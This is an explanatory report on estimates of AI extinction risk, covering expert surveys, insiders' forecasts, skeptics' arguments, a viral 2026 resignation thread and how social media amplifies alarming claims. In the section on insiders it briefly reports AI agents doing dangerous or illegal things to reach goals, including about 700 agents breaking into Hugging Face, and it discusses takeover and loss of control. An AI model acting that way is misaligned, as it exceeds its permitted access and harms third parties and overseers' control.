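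The definition of "catastrophe" matters even more. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That is over thirty times LEAP's 0.3 percent for the same date. But the MIT researchers counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, so an expert could give both answers without contradiction.

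A median also doesn't show how much the panelists differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were predicting.

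### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Before LEAP, the usual benchmark was a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

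The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80 percent. The median is the fifth answer, 5 percent. The mean is their total, 144, divided by nine, or 16 percent, and one person supplies more than half of that total. If that person had said 20 instead of 80, the mean would be about 9 percent and the median would still be 5.

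Four of these nine invented researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in the real survey did so, depending on the question. A journalist could give readers very different impressions of the same answers by truthfully reporting that the typical researcher said 5 percent, that the average was 16 percent, or that around four in ten said at least 10 percent.

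AI Impacts also tested whether wording mattered by randomly giving respondents different versions of the question. One version specified that humans' inability to control AI was the cause, and another set a limit of 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one of these restricted versions had a median of 10 percent, twice the median for the general question, even though adding a restriction can't make an event more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the result suggests that many answers were rough guesses.

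A larger change in wording can shift the answers far more. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues showed people examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. Still, the effect of wording is a reason not to treat the difference between 3 and 5 percent as meaningful.

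Even careful forecasters can misdescribe their own survey questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a member could expect 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be nearly sure that those people would be wrong. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

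Another weakness of the 2023 question was that it combined extinction with disempowerment. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the AI skeptic Nathan Hamiel objects that being disempowered is quite different from being dead. AI Impacts largely concedes this. It can't tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest the share is low. Saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction therefore overstates their answers.

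Another common complaint is that only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried people were more likely to answer, the median would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already worried. Other differences in who took part could still bias the result, but not all in the same direction. Women and people who had studied in Asia were both less likely to take part, but women expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

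Who is surveyed probably affects the result more than who declines to answer. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put a similar question to people attending a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. These people were interested enough in the subject to come, and Kestin and Soares asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

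AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but has not published the results yet, so the 2023 figures are still the latest from that series. They predate most of the AI systems that people now worry about.

### Forecasters against specialists

AI researchers know how AI works, but they may have no particular skill at prediction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease could agree with skilled forecasters, known as superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

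The superforecasters ended with a median estimate of about 2 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 percent of people by 2100, while the specialists ended with 12 percent. For extinction, the figures were 0.38 percent and about 3 percent. News reports sometimes give only one of these numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the 0.38 percent and IDM gives the 3 percent, so someone who read only one of the articles wouldn't learn that the two groups differed eightfold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussion didn't change minds on either side.

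The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

The groups' past accuracy gives no clear reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and the specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. On AI progress alone, the specialists have the better record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated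 progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

Todd's comparison is about what AI can do, which is a different thing to predict from whether AI will kill people. But it weakens any low estimate of the risk that assumes AI will improve slowly. If AI keeps improving faster than the LEAP experts expect, their estimate for rapid progress, 10 percent by 2100, summarizes their views better than the 5 percent they gave without a scenario.

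### What insiders said in the autumn of 2026

The highest estimates of 2026 came from individuals at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of over 10 percent in a reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the estimate as covering "the next decade", or until about September 2036. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

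The Free Press Journal reported that Hubinger's figure assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, but the post that Stanciuc quotes does not contain that condition. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, attached a very similar condition to his own estimate, so the newspaper may have mistakenly attributed his condition to Hubinger.

Williams wrote that extinction within a few years was very likely unless governments regulated AI or the companies agreed to slow down. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that when asked for a number, he said 70 percent over three years. He also said that regulation or a slowdown was still quite possible, so his overall estimate is lower than 70 percent if he thinks they would help. For example, if he gives intervention an even chance and thinks it would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be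 40 percent (half of 70 plus half of 10). That would still be very high, but reporting "70 percent" without the condition misrepresents him.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his remarks at the Hinton Lectures in November, where he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. Unlike Williams, he said the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

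In September, according to Sada El-Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, Christiano said he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without much more robust alignment, and that most people might die if that happened. Because a takeover might not kill everyone, his estimates can't be compared directly with Hubinger's, which is about everyone dying.

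These people have seen AI systems and internal research that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to listen to them. But there are only a few of them, and they chose to speak publicly. An Anthropic employee who thinks the risk is 0.5 percent has little reason to announce it, and few newspapers would report it if he did.

Their concern rests partly on past incidents. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that companies give AI agents goals and let them act on their own, and that the agents sometimes do dangerous or illegal things to reach those goals. In the Hugging Face hack, about 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face to solve a problem. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the newspaper that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy. If agents become much more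 capable before anyone can reliably control them, a similar failure could be far more damaging. The incidents show that control is imperfect now, but they don't show that it will fail completely.

### Why skeptics expect less

Gary Marcus accepts that AI is dangerous but, in a passage that Talking Points Memo quotes, says that Coxon exaggerates what it is likely to do anytime soon. He also argues that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the relevant fields. Someone who trains language models may have no special knowledge of how epidemics spread or how armies guard nuclear weapons. Marcus complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know, such as the mood inside the companies, from what was outside his expertise.

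Marcus's best-known claim is that AI won't kill everyone by 2030. This conflicts with Williams's forecast but hardly with LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave even a far smaller catastrophe only a 0.3 percent chance by then. A person can agree with Marcus about 2030 and still think the risk over the century is several percent.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, doubts that AI could kill everyone. He and his colleagues examined whether it could do so through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that they could not rule out extinction, but found that all three methods would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. Vermeer calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because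 each relies on assumptions that nobody can test.

Hamiel similarly wants anyone who predicts extinction to explain how it would happen. If they answer that a superintelligence would "figure it out", he says, they are describing magic. The RAND study is good evidence that killing every human by known methods is very hard, but it is weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of, which people who fear superintelligence expect it to find. Hamiel's complaint is still fair, because an appeal to unknown methods could support almost any prediction. Neither argument rules out permanent disempowerment, which would not require killing everyone.

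The psychologist Steven Pinker questions the idea of superintelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes his argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, AI will eventually surpass people without needing to be omniscient. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't become smarter than humans, but it doesn't fully answer Pinker's point about experiments. Even a brilliant system might need years of laboratory work to develop a new weapon, which would give people time to notice.

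### Why the evidence doesn't settle a number

Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent risk "not unreasonable", but the rest of his remark received less attention. He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly told The Irish Times that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless".

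*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasters lack a reliable basis for these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But no species has ever built something smarter than itself, and the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are weak evidence of whether people could control superintelligence. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact, but no such theory exists for AI. The remaining option is personal judgment, which may be well informed but which a skeptic has no obligation to accept.

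Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base costly policies on these numbers. Their argument applies to an estimate of 0.01 percent as much as to one of 10 percent, so a politician who dismisses the danger is also relying on a guess. AI Impacts likewise says that the answers to its survey are not reliable forecasts, but that they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

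Harford suggests that smaller disasters, which people can observe, might reveal something about larger ones. The LEAP experts who expected a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 thought it about as likely to happen by 2035 as between then and 2050, so their forecasts can be partly tested fairly soon. But a forecaster could be right about accidents that kill 50 people and wrong about events that kill 800 million, because many more safeguards have to fail for the larger disaster to happen.

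Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10 percent for the next decade and a skeptic's 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2036, she should favor the skeptic by only about 53 to 47, because Hubinger gave survival a 90 percent chance and the skeptic gave it 99.9 percent. Williams's forecast is bolder and easier to test. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and humanity is still here, someone who began evenly split between his 70 percent and the skeptic's 0.1 percent should favor the skeptic by about 77 to 23. If governments do step in, his forecast can't be tested this way.

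## How social media selects worst-case claims

Experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 70 percent, but people on social media don't see those estimates in proportion to how many experts hold them. An estimate reaches them only after someone turns it into a post or video, people click on it and share it, and the platform ranks it above other posts. News outlets may then report that it went viral. Even a slight preference for alarming claims at each stage can add up to a strong one.

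Suppose Ruth Hallam and nine colleagues each post an estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century. Their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 60 percent, with a median of 5. Only the 60 percent estimate goes viral. Viewers who take it as typical will conclude that experts expect extinction, although nine of the ten put the chance at 15 percent or less. Viewers who suspect that it spread because it was so high still can't correct for this unless they know how many other researchers gave estimates and what those estimates were.

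The highest estimate also tends to rise as more AI researchers post theirs, even if nobody has changed their mind. If one researcher in a hundred puts the risk above 50 percent, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a group of 300 has about a 95 percent chance.

### Who makes the content

Some warnings come from researchers' own accounts, and advocacy groups pay for others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that ControlAI, a nonprofit campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

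The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has funded 30 media projects since it launched a program for creators in 2025. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

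Sponsors gain access to an audience that already trusts the creator, but the creator doesn't always agree with them. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". Some sponsored videos avoid the direst forecasts and explain how quickly AI is improving or how existing systems have misbehaved. Creators also have their own reasons to choose the most dramatic version of a story. One creator turned a video that had flopped into a hit with 10 million views by changing "blackmail" to "murder" in its title.

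### What people click and share

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website that became popular in the 2010s by testing its headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained records of 22,743 of these trials, covering about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks. They analyzed the 12,448 trials that met their preset criteria.

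In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. The competing headlines belonged to the same story and visitors saw them at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. The effect was small. The average headline had a click rate of 1.39 percent, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views.

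An editor who always keeps the headline that gets the most clicks can drift toward gloomier wording over thousands of stories without intending to. The trials give less support to the idea that fear attracts clicks, because words expressing fear slightly lowered the click rate, while words expressing sadness raised it. The most common negative words in Upworthy's headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which suggest outrage or pity more than danger.

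The gap is larger for sharing. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them between 2019 and 2021. After adjusting for other features of the articles, they found that users shared negative ones 91 percent more. The difference was 98 percent on Facebook and 34 percent on Twitter, or 61 percent on Twitter when they counted retweets.

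If half of a newspaper's articles were negative and readers shared those 1.91 times as often, about two-thirds of the links to the paper on social media would lead to negative articles. Someone who got all their news from such links would think the paper gloomier than it is. But Watson and colleagues could not assign articles to readers at random, as Upworthy did with headlines, so people may have shared negative articles more often because the news in them was more important. Earlier research also gave mixed results, including a study of Dutch news in which positive articles were shared more.

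### How ranking by engagement works

A chronological feed shows people the newest posts from the accounts they follow. A feed ranked by engagement instead uses a system that predicts how likely a person is to like, reply to or repost each post it might show them. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get the post's score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

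A hypothetical platform gives one point for a like, ten for a reply and 20 for a repost. Hallam writes a careful post about her 5 percent estimate. The system predicts that 4 percent of viewers will like it, 0.2 percent will reply and 0.1 percent will repost it, for a score of 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.08. Her most pessimistic colleague writes that everyone is going to die. The system predicts that 3 percent will like this post, 1 percent will reply and 0.5 percent will repost it, for a score of 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.23. The second post scores almost three times as high even though fewer people are expected to like it. A reply counts for ten points whether it thanks or insults the author, so critics who answer an exaggerated post can help it spread.

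In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's live ranking system by comparing the posts it selected for users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. They reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) that the system favored emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is direct evidence that ranking by engagement can favor content people don't want, but the audit did not examine claims about AI, and the platform, now called X, has since changed its ranking.

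### The Coxon thread

At 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In the first message, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He then predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

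The sentence that spread most widely was in the third post, where Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He thought they kept building AI because many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly if they stopped.

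The last three posts were about what to do. Coxon called the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He was optimistic that AI companies in the United States could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they wanted to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

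The thread included no probability estimate and no secret documents. Coxon didn't say how many of "the people building AI" held the belief he described, or how likely they thought extinction was. Stanciuc noted that he had called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

People who already worked on AI risk were the first to spread the thread. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reposted it within 15 minutes, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative site skeptical of Coxon. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had about 50,000 followers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied 83 minutes after the thread went up, agreeing with Coxon and giving his own estimate of more than 10 percent. By the next morning, Senator Bernie Sanders was citing Coxon in support of a bill to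 pause advanced AI development. The investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang also reacted, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*.

Published view counts differ even for the same period. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* gives more than 90 million for the first 24 hours, while Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, an opinion article critical of the campaign around Coxon, gives more than 123 million. Around September 10, The Free Press Journal reported more than 115 million and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* more than 125 million. On the morning of September 13, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts in *I Agree With Jacob*. Kleine Zeitung later reported that 171 million people had read the message, but X counts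 views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of readers was smaller.

### From viral post to news story

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Interviews with Fox News, CBS, CNN, Axios and Wired followed. Much of the other coverage repeated the thread or reported on its popularity. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread so much further than earlier ones (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Four days later, Garfinkle (2026) argued in the same magazine that the message was not new and that people were now scared enough to believe it (*The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*).

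An earlier AI warning had also become news because it was popular. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that AI would soon take over most work done on a screen. His article reached 33 million views on X, and Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* then covered the argument over it. Stories like this send new readers to the original post, which adds to the views that made it news.

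Coxon's thread also spread abroad in retellings that relied on one another. The Croatian site Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* took its account from another outlet, 24 sata. Its text included Coxon's optimism about cooperation, but its headline featured the belief that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* moved from Coxon to a list of ways AI might end humanity, including nuclear war, none of which he had described in the thread. These retellings all went back to Coxon's posts, so they were not independent sources.

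### How long Coxon had worked at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The total seems right, since he joined OpenAI in 2023, but he spent nearly all of it at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which fits a Washington Post report, cited by Kleine Zeitung, that he started in May. Critics put his time there at about six weeks or less than two months. One of them, whose post Townhall reproduces, based this on a photograph from a July conference. paddo gives four months but also a July starting date, and these can't both be correct.

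The best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months, so a reader who took his opening post to mean a long career there would have been mistaken. The short stay affects some of his claims more than others. He could have learned what his colleagues feared by talking to them in his first few weeks. He had less opportunity to learn how executives make decisions, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, instead questioned his expertise, comparing him to an air-conditioning technician asked about climate change.

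Coxon also gave up stock by leaving Anthropic early. According to The Free Press Journal, employees must stay six months before they receive any, and he left two months short of that. He kept his stake in OpenAI, which might lose value if a campaign to slow the industry succeeded. These facts make it harder to argue that he raised the alarm to profit from stock, though they don't show that he was right about the danger.

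### Was the launch coordinated?

Skeptics soon asked how an almost unknown account could attract so much attention. Amuse on X points out that the Journal must have known about the resignation in advance, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended grants to two of the groups whose staff shared the thread early. The fund is associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. In 2022, Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a program funded by Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and that a scholarship doesn't prove anyone planted Coxon at the company.

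Some people went further and saw a coordinated campaign. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt but saw a well-orchestrated media strategy by an ideological movement that Coxon already belonged to. In late October, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a premeditated effort to win support for a government-imposed slowdown by using the resignation, the Hugging Face hack and an open letter by AI employees.

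By his own account, Coxon did a good deal of planning. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements. He told CNN that he had drafted the thread beforehand, revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". He also said he had asked about ten people to share it.

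This is hard to reconcile with what he said on Fox News on September 9. The host, Bret Baier, asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." The technology publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY., had worked with him on media appearances and tried to book him an interview for the same day. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays the report and adds that neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. He may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign. If the report is accurate, though, his answer gave viewers a false impression of how the publicity came about.

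The evidence therefore supports a planned launch, with advance notice to a newspaper, friends ready to share the thread and probably professional help. Companies and campaigners often launch things this way. There is no comparable evidence that anyone placed Coxon at Anthropic or told him what to say. Planning explains the first hour much better than the following week. Advocacy groups had been planning and paying for videos for over a year, and their most successful sponsored videos had fewer than 2 million views each.

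### Ranking or an insider's credibility?

View counts alone can't show how much of the thread's reach came from X's ranking and how much from Coxon's position as an insider. Separating the two would require X's records of whether each viewer found the thread through a repost by someone they followed, a recommendation or a news story. Comparing the thread with earlier warnings helps a little.

Insiders had given similar warnings before, but they drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg recalls that Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about 1 million. Both had worked directly on safety, which Coxon had not done for most of his career. An insider's credentials are therefore not enough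 to explain 170 million views. Ranking by engagement is not enough either, because X also ranked posts that way when Leike and Sharma resigned.

paddo argues that the difference lay in the replies. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues stayed silent, but this time senior people agreed in public. Besides Hubinger, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and the safety researcher Joe Benton described Coxon's account as "broadly accurate". One person's allegation began to look like something the companies had admitted.

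This is probably part of the answer, but the order of events is uncertain. Colleagues may have replied partly because the thread was already spreading. Dario Amodei said on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but by then the thread already had almost all of its views. Benton's support was also a little less striking than it seemed. Both paddo and Lichtenberg describe him as an Anthropic researcher, but according to Hindustan Times he had left the company in late August.

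Coxon's thread also had fewer reposts relative to its views, with about one for every 1,000, while Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts for 1 million views, or one for every 200. Coxon's viewers were therefore less inclined to repost. This would be expected if accounts with large followings shared the thread, or if X recommended it to many people who had no prior interest in the subject. It fits poorly with the idea that the thread spread mainly because its wording made ordinary viewers unusually eager to share it.

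Credibility and ranking probably reinforced each other. A reply from the head of alignment research at Anthropic persuades people, and it also provokes thousands of replies and reposts, which lead a ranking system to show the thread to more users. Lambert's explanation, that events such as the Hugging Face hack had made people more receptive, may also account for some of the reach.

### What ordinary feeds contained

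Coxon's thread was unlike most of what people see about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, which appeared by late July 2026, examined about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year, with more than 2 billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered critical ones by three to one. Most of them showed AI-generated memes and effects, offered help with work and careers, or demonstrated creative tools.

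Existential risk accounted for only 8 percent of views of the critical content, compared with 22 percent for creative theft, 19 percent for deepfakes and misinformation, and 13 percent for job loss. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk drew about 2 percent of all views. Many of the popular videos about it showed Geoffrey Hinton or summarized the opinions of other famous people who were worried about it.

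These figures have some weaknesses. Free Systems found the videos by searching for words linked to positive or negative views of AI, and language models then sorted them. A clip of dancing AI-generated pandas counted as embracing AI even if its maker had no opinion of it. One commenter objected that people also watch videos they dislike, so views don't measure approval. The analysis also left out X, where warnings of extinction were more common, and it predates September, when the share of such videos may have risen sharply. Even so, the analysis contradicts the common assumption that social media was already full of talk of extinction in the first half of 2026.

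Research on food videos suggests that frightening content does not always spread more widely. For *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, Shin and Chaudhary (2026) had an AI model classify 97,234 TikTok videos about food by whether they stirred up unnecessary fear, for example by calling ordinary ingredients poison. The fearful videos got 62 percent fewer views than the others. Viewers shared the fearful videos 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view, after adjustment for differences such as length and year, but these videos probably still got fewer shares in total because they had so many fewer views.

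The fearful videos did hold people's attention for longer than other food videos. They took about 1.6 times as long to receive half of their comments, and the comments were angrier and more negative. Replies that corrected a health claim were more common, but so were replies that heightened the alarm.

Extinction videos may behave differently from food videos, because food is a far more familiar subject than superintelligence and the warnings about food did not come from people who had resigned from famous companies. If they behave similarly, most will reach relatively few people, who will share them and argue about them for weeks. Journalists write about the few exceptions, such as Coxon's thread, and people remember them, so it is easy to overestimate how often alarming messages go viral.

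## What alarming messages do to beliefs about AI

Researchers can test whether warnings about AI change people's beliefs by choosing at random who sees one. The view counts for Jacob Coxon's thread don't measure what anyone came to believe. People who watch frightening content about AI may have been worried before they started, so surveys of them don't show whether the content changed their beliefs. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that Americans who were lonelier, more neurotic or less familiar with technology tended to expect worse from AI. If such people also watch more alarming videos, fear and viewing will be correlated even if the videos change nobody's mind.

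### What extinction headlines changed

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary between topics.

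Participants then rated various outcomes. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant how likely the harm was within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
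|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
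| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects existed, the usual threshold would produce three or four false positives on average.

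The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on the five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. That is a modest effect, though people read only five headlines. On the ten-point scale, the difference was not statistically significant.

It is less clear whether the headlines would raise anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first study that their question about AI's capabilities might confuse whether AI could do something with whether it will. A reader can become more convinced that AI could destroy humanity and still think it very unlikely.

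### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics such as Nature's editors worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, people who read extinction headlines should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who read no headlines.

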